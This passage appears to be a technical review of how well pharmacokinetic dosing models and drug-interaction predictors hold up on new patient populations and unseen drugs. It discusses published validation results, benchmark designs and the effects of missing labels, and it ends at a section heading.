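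Most patients receive vancomycin in separate infusions, which makes a single level harder to interpret. A low level just before the next dose could mean a high clearance or a small volume of distribution, and the software uses population values to distinguish them. A second level from another point in the same dosing interval shows how steeply the concentration falls, which gives the ratio of clearance to volume.

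Bayesian updating also depends on an accurate dosing history. Amooei, Biyani and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Models to Optimize Tacrolimus Dosing in Solid Organ Transplantation*, point out that if a patient misses a dose and nobody records it, the low drug level looks like fast clearance. The software then recommends a higher dose, when the patient only needed to take the dose already prescribed. None of the 115 studies in their review used data on whether patients took their medicine.

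### Vancomycin in critically ill patients

Xu and colleagues reviewed 16 population models of vancomycin in critically ill adults. Typical clearance in the one-compartment models ranged from 1.66 to 7.23 L/h. For a 24-hour exposure of 480 mg·h/L, the lowest clearance implies a dose of about 800 mg a day and the highest about 3,470 mg. Only four of the 16 models had been tested on independent data.

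The reviewers then tested three of the models on 46 drug levels from 30 intensive-care patients at a hospital in Shenyang, China. They included only patients with complete records, so missing creatinine values did not contribute to the errors.

| Model | Source patients | Levels tested | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Within 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medellín | Spain, none on continuous dialysis | 46, from all patients | +76.6% | 104.8% | 15.2% |
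| Kovacevic | Bosnia and Herzegovina, none on continuous dialysis | 31, from patients not on dialysis | −12.4% | 62.2% | 29.0% |
| Udy | Belgium, all on continuous dialysis | 15, from patients on dialysis | +26.9% | 90.1% | 26.7% |

Xu and colleagues required at least half of the predictions to be within 30% of the measured level, and no model came close.

They suggest dialysis as one cause. Eight of the 30 patients (26.7%) were on continuous dialysis, compared with none in the Medellín and Kovacevic source populations. Dialysis removes vancomycin, so a model with no term for it will underestimate clearance and predict levels that are too high. This is concept shift, because the same inputs now correspond to lower drug levels. In a study by Kanji and colleagues, one of the 16, a slow form of dialysis more than doubled clearance from 2.4 L/h.

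This explanation fits the Medellín model's large positive error, but it can't apply to the Kovacevic model, which the reviewers tested only on patients who weren't on dialysis. The Kovacevic and Udy models were both tested on patients whose dialysis status matched that of the patients they were built on, and their mean absolute errors were still 62% and 90%.

The clearance formulas probably contributed. At the Shenyang patients' average creatinine clearance of 134 mL/min, the Medellín model predicts a vancomycin clearance of 3.6 L/h, or 2.8 L/h for the two thirds on a ventilator. The Kovacevic model predicts 5.1 L/h. Xu and colleagues also mention differences in assays, sampling times and body weight, but a test on 30 patients at one hospital can't separate these causes.

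The averages also make the models look somewhat worse than they were for a typical patient. The lowest measured level was 2.66 mg/L, and a prediction of 10 mg/L for that sample would be an error of +276%. The Udy model's mean signed error was +27%, but its median was close to zero.

All three models fitted much better once the software had the measured levels, but the reviewers then compared its output with those same levels, so the improvement doesn't show that the models forecast future levels better. Xu and colleagues warn that with so few samples per patient, the match may be only apparent. The same caution applies to a test of four published models of mycophenolate, another transplant drug, in 31 Chinese kidney recipients. According to *Model-informed AUC-guided monitoring of enteric-coated mycophenolate sodium*, all four failed without measured levels. One model's median absolute error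 fell from 81.5% to 25.0% when it used them.

Results for another antibiotic, daptomycin, suggest that a hospital can't avoid these errors just by choosing a model built on similar patients. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning framework for precision dosing of daptomycin*, tested five published models on 20 intensive-care patients with infections, without using any measured drug levels. The models' mean absolute errors ranged from 29% to 106%, and the model built on critically ill patients did worst.

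Zhang and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model on 90,000 simulated concentration profiles generated from nine published models. Its error in the same 20 real patients was 23%, against 29% for the best published model. This is a fairer comparison than the one they make, with the published models' average of 58%. In 19 real patients on dialysis, the machine-learning model had an error of 22%, against 24% for a published dialysis model. Comparing several models on the hospital's own past patients, then continuing to monitor the prediction error, is safer than choosing a model by its label.

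### Tacrolimus after a transplant

Tacrolimus is harder to model than vancomycin. Patients absorb varying amounts of each oral dose, and the drug binds to red blood cells, whose number changes after surgery. People with a working copy of the liver-enzyme gene CYP3A5 need 1.2 to 2.2 times the usual dose, according to Amooei and colleagues. In liver recipients, clearance also changes as the new liver recovers. A model built on patients six months after a transplant may therefore fail for patients in their first week, even at the same hospital.

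Amooei and colleagues reviewed 115 studies, only ten of which tested their models on external data. Models generally did poorly in such tests, with fewer than half of their predictions within 30% of the measured drug level. The reviewers describe a 2016 evaluation by Zhao and colleagues of 16 models for kidney transplant recipients. At first, none of the models got half of its predictions within that range, but they improved when Bayesian forecasting added two or three earlier drug levels.

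Some failures have an identifiable cause. In another evaluation from the review, Kirubakaran and colleagues tested 17 tacrolimus models on heart transplant recipients. All 17 predicted tacrolimus levels that were too low in patients who also took an azole antifungal, which slows the breakdown of tacrolimus. A doctor who relied on such a prediction would give too much tacrolimus. The models that had already passed an external validation elsewhere failed here too.

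Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-learning model to predict the tacrolimus concentration and suggest optimal dose*, show how much a model's accuracy in a new country can depend on measured drug levels. They trained models on liver transplant recipients in Seoul and tested them on other patients from the same hospital and on 106 liver transplant recipients in the United States. The table gives each model's median absolute error with and without earlier drug levels as inputs.

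| Model | Seoul, with levels | US, with levels | Seoul, without levels | US, without levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 16.7% | 22.3% | 25.3% | 57.7% |
| Decision trees | 18.5% | 33.1% | 25.6% | 58.4% |
| Linear regression | 19.3% | 26.8% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Population pharmacokinetic | 19.0% | 23.4% | 48.4% | 47.7% |

When given earlier drug levels, the neural network had an error only a few points higher in the US patients, slightly below that of the pharmacokinetic model. Without those levels, the network's error more than doubled and varied widely between training runs. The pharmacokinetic model then had the lowest error in the US, but only because the other models had deteriorated so much. Its predictions were already off by nearly half in Seoul.

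The neural network's predictions for the US patients were also too high, by a median of 9% with measured tacrolimus levels and 46% without them. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Asian patients absorb more of each dose, so a model trained on patients in Seoul would predict too much drug in the blood of other patients. They say differences in how the two sets of laboratories measured tacrolimus could have the same effect.

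Yu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism‐informed machine learning for individualized tacrolimus dose adjustment*, tested whether adding pharmacokinetic equations to a machine-learning model makes it work better on patients from another hospital. They trained on 1,624 kidney recipients at the University of Michigan and, without retraining, tested on 164 from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. All the data came from the first week after the transplant. The Boston patients took lower doses, and their tacrolimus levels averaged 6.7 ng/mL, compared with 9.7 ng/mL in the Michigan patients.

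A purely learned model in this study predicts the next level directly. In a hybrid model, the machine-learning part instead estimates α, which converts a dose into a concentration, and the elimination rate k is either estimated in the same way or fixed in advance. The predicted level is then the sum of what remains of each earlier dose:

C(t) = Σ α × Dᵢ × e^(−k(t − tᵢ))

where Dᵢ is the dose taken at time tᵢ. For a given patient, doubling every dose therefore doubles the predicted level. The conventional comparison was a published population model, with its clearance re-estimated from the Michigan data and updated with each patient's earlier levels.

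| Model | Within 30%, Michigan | Within 30%, Boston | Mean signed error, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid neural network | 73.9% | 74.7% | −3.2% |
| Hybrid decision trees | 73.1% | 75.4% | −4.2% |
| Learned neural network | 73.8% | 74.9% | −8.7% |
| Learned decision trees | 73.4% | 70.9% | −13.9% |
| Conventional model | 65.4% | 64.7% | +6.2% |

Every model kept most of its accuracy by this measure. The hybrids' main advantage over the purely learned models was smaller bias. When Yu and colleagues varied the dose, the levels predicted by the purely learned models rose in irregular steps or failed to double when the dose doubled. That is a serious fault in a dosing tool, because doctors use it to compare doses.

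The conventional model did worse than the rest, but it was at a disadvantage because Yu and colleagues had removed the CYP3A5 gene from it, as most Michigan records had no result for that gene. Every prediction in the study used at least one earlier drug level, so the results don't apply to the first dose.

Yu and colleagues also looked back at the doses that Michigan doctors had given. When the dose matched the hybrid neural network's recommendation, 51.3% of levels reached the target range, compared with 23.4% when it didn't. This is encouraging but doesn't show that following the model would help, because doctors may have found the right dose more easily in patients whose levels were also easier for the model to predict.

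### Learned, mechanistic and hybrid models outside their training range

The Boston patients differed from the Michigan patients, but not drastically. Researchers have used simulation to test models on patients much less like those in their training data, because in a simulation they can calculate the true best dose for every patient.

*Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (Meir, Linial and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of dosing propofol, the most widely used intravenous anesthetic. It used the age, sex, weight, height and opioid use of 12,155 real patients from MIMIC-IV, but simulated their drug levels with a detailed model that other researchers had built on about 1,000 people. The task was to choose the dose that would bring the concentration in the brain closest to a target.

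The mechanistic method used an older set of equations, which came from 24 healthy adults. The learned method was a neural network with no such equations. The hybrid kept the older equations and added learned corrections, in the form

rate of change = old equations + correction A + correction B × infusion rate

Correction B adjusts the effect of the drug being infused, and correction A adjusts everything else. Meir and colleagues trained the networks only on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or less.

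| Simulated test group | Smallest dose error | Largest dose error |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training patients | Learned | Mechanistic |
| Over 60 or BMI over 30 | Hybrid | Mechanistic |
| Over 60 and BMI over 30 | Hybrid | Learned |

The learned model went from performing best where it had data to performing worst where it had the least. Although the equations were too simple, they limited the hybrid's errors in older and heavier patients. However, the simulated data came from a pharmacokinetic model, which probably favored methods with built-in pharmacokinetic equations. Meir and colleagues also caution that a hybrid helps only when its equations are incomplete but broadly right. If the equations are badly wrong, a purely learned model may do better, and if they are already accurate, the learned corrections may only add noise.

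In *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing* (2026), Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues show more clearly how much error wrong equations can cause. They simulated kidney transplant recipients taking tacrolimus and made elimination saturable, meaning that the body removes a smaller share of the drug as its level rises. Each method used three blood levels at a patient's current dose to predict exposure at that dose and at a different one.

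| Method (simulated patients) | Median error, current dose | Median error, different dose |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian forecasting, correct equations | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| Bayesian forecasting, assuming constant clearance | 8.7% | 29.5% |
| New neural model, trained on patients seen at two doses | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| Earlier neural model, trained on single visits | 11.9% | 60.4% |

All four methods look acceptable at the current dose, so a hospital that checked predictions only at that dose could not tell that two of the methods fail when the dose changes. The simulation doesn't show how large this problem is for real tacrolimus patients, because Maurel and colleagues assumed saturable elimination.

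The new neural model's stated uncertainty was also unreliable. A 95% interval should contain the true value for 95 out of 100 patients, but at a different dose the model's intervals contained the true exposure for only 46% of the simulated patients. For a variant that handled the dose differently, the figure was 32%. The different doses were all within the training range of 1 to 8 mg, so the intervals failed even without extrapolation beyond that range. Although the median error was only about 13%, a doctor who read such an interval as a safety margin would be badly misled.

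The model predicted exposure less accurately in real patients than in simulated ones. Maurel and colleagues tested it on 32 kidney recipients, using the levels from one visit to predict exposure at the next. When trained only on simulated patients, it had a median error of 32.6%, worse than the 23.4% from assuming that exposure would stay the same. Further training on the other real patients reduced the error to 21.1%, compared with 24.5% for Bayesian forecasting with a published model. With so few patients, these differences are uncertain.

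Learned models also have difficulty with real records because doctors give more of a drug to patients who eliminate it quickly, so doses aren't assigned at random. In another simulation, Maurel and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the training data, and an existing neural model learned less than half of the true effect of a dose change. For patients who had been taking 800 mg, it overestimated exposure at 350 mg by a median of 88%.

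Doctors in intensive care give vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is falling, so a model trained on these patients' records may wrongly learn that vasopressors lower it. Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, describe PhysioWorld, a model that prevents this error by fixing the direction of drug effects in advance. It predicts vital signs, not drug levels, and the researchers trained and tested it on real hospital records.

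PhysioWorld makes each prediction twice, once with the recorded doses and once with those doses set to zero. The difference is its estimate of the drugs' effect. It checks this estimate against 70 rules from pharmacology, such as "vasopressors raise blood pressure", which cover 28 drugs. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the model sets it to zero; otherwise, the size of the effect still comes from the data.

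To test how changes in dosing practice affect the models' accuracy, the researchers trained them on patients who had received little of a drug and tested them on those who had received a lot, and vice versa. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) averaged over nine vital signs. The last row gives the error of a simple rule that uses the latest measurement as its prediction.

| Method | Same kind of patients | Changed vasopressor doses | Changed sedative doses |
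|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioWorld | 7.95 | 9.42 | 9.21 |
| Same network without rules | 7.95 | 11.15 | 11.60 |
| Rules applied only to the final prediction | 7.92 | 9.65 | 9.38 |
| Repeat the latest value | 10.57 | 10.83 | 10.91 |

As soon as dosing habits changed, the network without the rules did worse than repeating the latest value. Applying the rules only to the final prediction recovered most of the loss, so the more elaborate design adds little beyond the rules. The content of the rules matters, since reversing all 70 directions made the model do worse than having no rules. Directions estimated from the hospital records agreed with pharmacology only 48% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

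Doctors can't use the rules to choose a dose, because the rules specify only the direction of a drug's effect. They also don't apply when a patient takes two drugs that push the same vital sign in opposite directions, such as a vasopressor and a sedative.

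## Predicting interactions for drugs the model has never seen

When a drug is new, nobody has recorded its interactions, so a model has to predict them from older drugs that resemble it. Measured blood levels can correct a dosing model that is inaccurate for a new population, but an interaction model has no equivalent data for a new drug. Published accuracy figures are often a poor guide to how well these predictions work, because the usual test contains no new drugs.

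### Learning from a network of known interactions

Developers usually treat known interactions as a network in which each drug is a point and each interaction is a line between two points. The model's task is to predict the missing lines. Many models do this by similarity. Dewulf, Stock and De Baets (2021), in *Cold-Start Problems in Data-Driven Prediction of Drug–Drug Interaction Effects*, use a formula that, without its term for the type of side effect, is

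score(d, d′) = Σ A(a, b) × k(d, a) × k(d′, b)

The sum covers all pairs of drugs a and b in the training data, and k measures how similar two drugs are. Training sets the weights A so that the scores match the known interactions. If the database lists an interaction between the antibiotic clarithromycin and the cholesterol drug simvastatin, a new drug that resembles simvastatin will tend to get a higher score with clarithromycin.

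Other models describe each drug using a wider network that also contains proteins, enzymes and diseases. In *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction*, Celebi, Uyar and colleagues (2019) generated random walks through such a network and treated each walk as a sentence. They then used a language-processing method to turn each drug into 100 numbers, which were similar for drugs with similar surroundings in the network. A classifier used a pair's 200 numbers to predict whether the two drugs interact. Before generating the walks, the researchers deleted the drug-drug interactions from the network so that the numbers could not contain the answer.

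Graph neural networks update each drug's numerical representation using those of its neighbors, but a new drug has no neighbors in the interaction network. *Adaptive attention routing multimodal expert graph neural network for drug-drug interaction prediction* (2026) describes a workaround that builds the new drug's representation from those of the most similar training drugs.

Most of this research uses two databases, DrugBank and TWOSIDES. DrugBank describes each interaction in a standard sentence, such as "The metabolism of drug 2 can be decreased when combined with drug 1." Researchers sort these sentences into types, and a common version of the data has 1,710 drugs, 188,509 interactions and 86 types. TWOSIDES is built from side-effect reports that doctors, patients and manufacturers sent to surveillance systems. It links 63,473 pairs among 645 drugs to effects, from nausea to heart attack,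 that were reported more often than the drugs' individual effects would explain.

### Why random splits inflate the scores

Researchers test a predictor by hiding some known interactions, mixing them with pairs the database doesn't list, and measuring how well the model tells the two groups apart. They usually choose the hidden pairs at random, so each drug in a hidden pair still has most of its interactions in the training data. Celebi and colleagues' DrugBank data contained 253,449 interactions among 2,124 drugs, an average of 239 partners per drug. If researchers hide a tenth of the pairs, the average drug still has about 215 partners in the training data.

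A model can score well on such a test without learning any pharmacology. Some drugs interact with a large share of all others, and a model can flag every pair that contains one of them. If a drug interacts with nine members of a drug class, the model can also predict that it interacts with the tenth. This second shortcut is useful for finding missing interactions between old drugs, but neither works for a drug with no listed interactions.

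Models now score close to the maximum on tests where the training and test sets share drugs. *CMCL-DDI* reports 98.26% accuracy on DrugBank and 90.25% on TWOSIDES in this setting.

### Hiding whole drugs

An unseen-drug test withholds whole drugs from training, rather than only certain pairs of drugs. In the version called S1, one drug in each test pair is absent from training, as when a doctor prescribes a newly approved drug alongside an established one. In S2, both drugs are absent.

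Celebi and colleagues divided the drugs into ten groups and hid one group at a time. They trained on interactions between two remaining drugs and ran two tests: S1 used interactions between a remaining drug and a hidden one, and S2 used interactions between two hidden drugs. Hiding 10% of the drugs leaves about 81% of all possible pairs for training, 18% for S1 and 1% for S2. The table gives the AUROC of two classifiers that used the same drug descriptions.

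| Classifier | Random split | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The random forest, the more flexible method, had a large lead on the random split but lost it when both drugs were new. Celebi and colleagues also trained on the February 2015 version of DrugBank and tested on interactions added by the July 2018 version. The random forest scored 0.80, the same as in S1, although the added interactions could include pairs of older drugs.

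Dewulf and colleagues set four tasks of increasing difficulty on TWOSIDES data and reported AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of a model's warnings that are right, and recall is the share of real interactions that it flags. Random guessing scores 0.02 on the precision-recall area because only 2% of the possible combinations of two drugs and an effect appear in the data.

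| What the training data contain | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Other effects of the same pair | 0.957 | 0.557 |
| Both drugs, but not as a pair | 0.919 | 0.286 |
| Only one of the drugs (S1) | 0.910 | 0.221 |
| Neither drug (S2) | 0.843 | 0.112 |

AUROC fell by about an eighth from the easiest task to the hardest, while the area under the precision-recall curve fell by four fifths. Unlisted combinations outnumber listed ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false warnings than correct ones, and AUROC doesn't reflect this. When Dewulf and colleagues rescored the same method on the easiest task using equal numbers of listed and unlisted combinations, the precision-recall area rose from 0.557 to 0.957. Celebi and colleagues used balanced sets like this, which are far from the proportions in actual use.

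The strongest predictions were still informative. In S1, 73% of the pairs that Dewulf and colleagues' model picked out had at least one listed effect, compared with 31% of all possible pairs (63,473 of 207,690). They give the background rate as 70%, which would make the result almost worthless, but that figure doesn't match the counts. The model also described each drug by its known side effects when taken alone. Many of these emerge only after a drug is in wide use, so the developer of a new drug would lack much of this information.

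In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran S1 and S2 tests on 1,900 approved drugs and 565,731 interactions from DrugBank's January 2025 release. These are the AUROC values for four of their methods.

| Method | Both drugs seen | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKG-FENN (biomedical networks and chemical structure) | 0.999 | 0.703 | 0.563 |
| DeepDDI (chemical similarity) | 0.997 | 0.819 | 0.672 |
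| TextDDI (written drug descriptions) | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.658 |
| EmerGNN (biomedical network) | 0.980 | 0.799 | 0.707 |

The method that scored best on familiar drugs scored worst on new ones. In S2, MKG-FENN flagged 99.96% of all pairs as interactions, so its warnings carried almost no information. A hospital or database editor who chose a predictor by its random-split score could easily choose the wrong one.

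Liang and colleagues got the best S2 result on the full set of 1,900 drugs, 0.764, by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on interactions and supplying it with facts about each drug. On a subset of 800 drugs, the model caught 89–93% of interactions where DrugBank records an enzyme, transporter or target shared by both drugs that could explain the interaction, but only 40–62% of the rest. About two thirds of the interactions in the dataset have no such recorded link. For example, aspirin and warfarin both increase bleeding, but aspirin acts on platelets and warfarin on clotting factors, so their effects combine in the patient without a shared target.

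### Hiding whole families of drugs

In an ordinary S1 or S2 test, researchers choose the hidden drugs at random, so a hidden drug often has close chemical relatives in the training data, which a truly new drug may not have. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking drug–drug interaction prediction methods*, built DDI-Ben to test predictors on drugs that differ from those they were trained on. When they plotted drugs by chemical structure, drugs from the same period often clustered together: ibuprofen and its relatives in the 1980s, blood-pressure drugs such as ramipril in the 1990s, and a family of hepatitis C drugs in the 2010s.

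They measure the similarity of two drugs with the Tanimoto coefficient. A program first converts each molecule into a fingerprint, a list of the structural features it contains. In the usual case, where a feature is either present or absent, the coefficient is

S(u, v) = features in both drugs / features in at least one of them

The similarity between two drugs runs from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical fingerprints. The method links every pair of drugs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, γ. Drugs connected by a chain of these links form a cluster, and the whole cluster goes into either the known set or the new set.

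Take five drugs with invented similarities: the painkillers ibuprofen, flurbiprofen and fenoprofen, and the blood-pressure drugs ramipril and quinapril.

| Pair | Similarity | Linked at γ = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen and flurbiprofen | 0.55 | Yes |
| Flurbiprofen and fenoprofen | 0.60 | Yes |
| Ibuprofen and fenoprofen | 0.40 | No |
| Ramipril and quinapril | 0.70 | Yes |
| Any painkiller and any blood-pressure drug | 0.20 | No |

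The links produce two clusters, one for each kind of drug. Ibuprofen and fenoprofen are in the same cluster because flurbiprofen connects them, even though their similarity to each other is below the threshold. If the painkillers go into the known set, the model trains on their three pairs. The S1 test contains the six mixed pairs, and the S2 test contains only ramipril with quinapril. A random split might have put ramipril in the known set and quinapril in the new one, and the model could have copied ramipril's interactions for quinapril.

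The threshold γ is the maximum similarity allowed between a new drug and any known drug, so lowering it makes the test harder. At 0.65, only the blood-pressure drugs would stay linked, so flurbiprofen could be a known drug and fenoprofen a new one. At 0.15, all five drugs would form one cluster and couldn't be split into known and new.

### Checking the split against approval dates

Shen and colleagues found US approval dates for 886 of their 1,710 DrugBank drugs and used them to compare eight ways of splitting drugs. A perfect split would put every drug approved before a given cutoff year in the known set and every later one in the new set. Each misplaced drug adds a penalty equal to the number of years between its approval and the cutoff. With a cutoff of 2000, a drug from 2012 in the known set adds 12. A method's consistency index is the largest total penalty among the eight methods divided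 by that method's total, so the worst method scores 1 and better ones score higher. The cluster split scored highest across the cutoffs.

This support is weaker than it seems, because the index only ranks the methods against each other and nearly half of the drugs had no date. The published algorithm also assigns clusters to the known and new sets at random, without any information about which drugs are newer. If every drug has the same chance of landing in the new set, its expected penalty is the same whether or not the rest of its cluster moves with it. The higher index must therefore come from something else, perhaps the clusters' uneven sizes. DDI-Ben is best understood as a test on chemically unfamiliar drugs, which may not resemble the drugs approved in the next decade.

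### How much accuracy the methods lost

For DrugBank, the researchers scored how well each method identified the type of interaction. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and averaged it over all 86 types, so rare types count as much as common ones. The table gives the scores in percent for seven of the ten methods.

| Method | Information used | S1, random drugs | S1, whole clusters | S2, random drugs | S2, whole clusters |
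|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDI-GPT | Text and network | 57.3 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| TextDDI | Text | 56.8 | 36.7 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| EmerGNN | Structure and network | 56.9 | 34.0 | 22.5 | 3.1 |
| SAGAN | Structure | 51.3 | 22.3 | 18.8 | 8.1 |
| SSI-DDI | Structure | 50.5 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| TIGER | Structure and network | 47.0 | 25.7 | 11.9 | 2.9 |
| Simple neural network | Structure | 12.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 2.8 |

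The two methods built on language models, DDI-GPT and TextDDI, did best when whole clusters were new. In S1, they lost 20 to 21 points, slightly less than the 23 EmerGNN lost. In S2, they lost about 7 points, while EmerGNN lost 19. Even so, a score of 11.6 is far too low to rely on the predicted type of interaction.

The advantage nearly disappeared on TWOSIDES. When both drugs came from clusters absent from the training data, EmerGNN had an AUROC of 0.605, DDI-GPT 0.604 and TextDDI 0.603. EmerGNN's score fell further than the others only because it started higher, at 0.725. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with another splitting method, DataSAIL. Performance again fell sharply, and DDI-GPT again did best under the shift.

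### Why the text-based methods lost less

Shen and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to the written drug descriptions. A new drug's chemical fingerprint may match nothing in the training data, but a sentence about the receptor it blocks can also describe drugs the model was trained on.

One example pairs aclidinium, an inhaled drug for lung disease, with butylscopolamine, a drug for abdominal cramps. Both block muscarinic receptors, through which the nervous system tightens smooth muscle. Given the full descriptions of both drugs, the classifier wrongly predicted that aclidinium would weaken butylscopolamine's effect on the airways. TextDDI first uses a language model to pick out the relevant sentences. Given only those sentences, the classifier correctly predicted that the drugs would add to each other's anticholinergic effects, which come from blocking these receptors.

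Another possible explanation is that the language models' pretraining text included descriptions of the "new" drugs in DDI-Ben, and even of their interactions. These drugs are real, and some have been on sale for decades. Hiding a drug from the interaction data does not remove it from the pretraining text. Later training does not reliably erase what a model has memorized, either. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that up to 87% of the content that models memorized from medical text remained after fine-tuning.

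Liang and colleagues found mixed evidence of such memory in the S2 test. Without fine-tuning, the open models they tried performed at about chance, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.55. Recall was no higher for older drugs, about which more has been written. Both findings count against memory as the main explanation. But two larger commercial models scored well above chance without any training on the task, GPT-4o at 0.710 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.751. Their prompts contained both the drugs' names and facts about them, so either could explain these scores.

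The most direct check was to replace the drug names with placeholders. The fine-tuned model's AUROC fell by only 0.017 overall. Hiding the names made almost no difference for interactions with a recorded shared enzyme, transporter or target, but it lowered AUROC by 0.034 to 0.044 for the rest. Some of that drop could reflect remembered interactions, but it could also come from losing information in the names themselves, since endings such as "-pril" identify a drug's class. A drug may also still be identifiable without its name, because a list of its enzymes and targets can be nearly as distinctive.

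Memory therefore doesn't seem to explain most of this model's performance, but these checks don't show whether the same is true of TextDDI and DDI-GPT, which are different models and take longer descriptions as input. A cleaner test would use drugs that reached the market after the model's training text was collected. It would also have to use the descriptions available at approval, which are less detailed than those of a drug that has been in use for ten years.

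### Newer and larger models

Handling new drugs is now a central design goal for interaction predictors, according to the review *Computational approaches for drug–drug interaction prediction*. But another review, *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions*, finds that systematic tests on unseen drugs are still underrepresented and that researchers define them in different ways.

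*OpenDDI* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on common datasets and withheld 30% of the drugs from training. It reports the results as percentages without naming the measure. Ryus and ZS-DDIE are existing collections of interactions sorted by type.

| Method | Ryus, drugs seen | Ryus, drugs withheld | ZS-DDIE, drugs seen | ZS-DDIE, drugs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKG-FENN | 89.6 | 41.9 | 82.1 | 37.8 |
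| MRCGNN | 88.5 | 55.7 | 80.4 | 35.5 |
| CASTER | 87.7 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 55.8 |
| DeepDDI | 77.9 | 58.5 | 72.0 | 25.9 |

MKG-FENN again fell from first place to last on one of the datasets. CASTER, which describes drugs by their chemical substructures, lost the least on both, but still about 20 points. The test doesn't separate pairs with one new drug from pairs with two, so it can't show how much of the loss came from each kind.

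Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Drug-Drug Interaction Modeling as Generalizable Relation Learning*, found that a larger model isn't enough to make predictions reliable for new drugs, even though it can learn more chemistry in advance. They compared three pretrained chemical models on interactions in which one drug changes the metabolism of another, and the largest wasn't consistently the best. Full retraining helped when the test drugs were familiar, but when both were new, it was not reliably better than leaving the pretrained model unchanged.

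GenRel-DDI keeps one pretrained model frozen and trains a second one, together with a module that compares the two drugs. The frozen model stops the descriptions of unseen drugs from drifting during training. GenRel-DDI's AUROC was 0.993 for new pairs of familiar drugs, 0.892 with one drug unseen and 0.805 with both unseen. The best earlier method scored 0.789 with both drugs unseen, the hardest test. GenRel-DDI improved on that by 0.016, but its own score still fell by 0.188 from the easiest test to the hardest. Its accuracy on the hardest test was 55%, in a task with four possible answers.

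### When an unlisted pair is not a safe pair

Researchers count unlisted drug pairs as non-interactions in these tests, as they do in training. Liang and colleagues state that such pairs are unlabeled, not verified as safe. A pair may be unlisted because somebody tested it and found no interaction, or because nobody has tested it.

DrugBank's growth suggests how many interactions a database can be missing. The versions that Celebi and colleagues used listed 96,942 interactions in February 2015 and 288,856 in July 2018. The January 2025 release listed more than 1.4 million. Many of the additions involve newly added drugs, but a model trained in 2015 would have learned to treat some of the drug pairs listed later as safe.

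Interactions missing from the list also distort test scores. Suppose a test contains 1,000 listed interactions and 1,000 unlisted pairs, and 100 of the unlisted pairs do interact. A perfect model would flag 1,100 pairs, but the test would count 100 of them as false alarms, so the model's measured precision would be 91%. If it gave every real interaction the same high score, its AUROC would be 0.95.

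Dewulf and colleagues' model predicted an interaction between quazepam, a sleeping pill, and haloperidol, an antipsychotic. The test counted this prediction as wrong because the TWOSIDES database had no entry for the pair. The prediction appears to have been correct, though, since a public interaction checker listed the interaction.

Interactions are unlikely to be missing from the data at random. Doctors prescribe some combinations often and report their side effects, while a rarely prescribed combination can stay unlisted even if it is dangerous. A model can therefore learn which drugs researchers have studied instead of which drugs interact. The problem is worst for a drug that has just reached the market, because almost all of its pairs are unstudied and so unlisted. Tests on unseen drugs understate this problem because most of the drugs they treat as new are old ones, with years of recorded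 interactions to score predictions against.

Filling gaps in the data by machine can introduce wrong labels. Jin and colleagues used language models to supply uncertain labels in their new datasets, which contain more than 5.3 million interactions. In separate tests where they deliberately corrupted labels, every method performed steadily worse as the share of wrong labels rose. They caution that predictions should not replace expert judgment or clinical validation. The predictions can still serve their usual purpose of selecting drug pairs for laboratory tests, where a false alarm leads to an unnecessary test rather than depriving a patient of treatment.

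### From a predicted interaction to harm in a patient

A correct prediction can protect a patient only after an editor confirms it and adds it to an alert database, and only if the patient's medication list includes both drugs. Even then, the prediction doesn't show how much the interaction matters for that patient.

*Pharmacokinetic Interactions for Drugs with a Long Half-Life* simulates interactions in which a second drug reduces the clearance of bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug, to 50% or 20% of normal. If the dose is unchanged, exposure doubles at 50% clearance and rises fivefold at 20%. A model that predicts only whether two drugs interact gives the same answer for both cases. Even doubled exposure may be harmless at a low dose but dangerous at a dose already near the toxic limit.

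Kidney function can also change the size of the effect. In an invented example, a healthy person clears a drug at 4 liters an hour, half through the kidneys and half through a liver enzyme. A second drug blocks 80% of the enzyme's activity. The table compares a healthy patient with one who has lost 80% of their kidney function, both taking 480 mg of the first drug a day.

| Patient | Exposure without the second drug | Exposure with it |
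|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 120 mg·h/L | 200 mg·h/L |
| Poor kidneys | 200 mg·h/L | 600 mg·h/L |

The interaction raises exposure by two thirds in the healthy patient and triples it in the patient whose kidneys can no longer compensate for the blocked enzyme.

The length of time a patient takes an interacting drug matters because drug levels take time to rise. In the bedaquiline simulation, a drug that blocks clearance takes effect on the day the patient starts it, while one that speeds up clearance takes about a week. The level of the affected drug then changes gradually. If that drug's half-life is normally two days and its clearance drops to 20% of normal, the half-life becomes ten days. Its level would reach about 2.2 times the usual level after five days on the blocking drug, and five times after several months.

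## Changes in formularies, drug codes and prescribing habits

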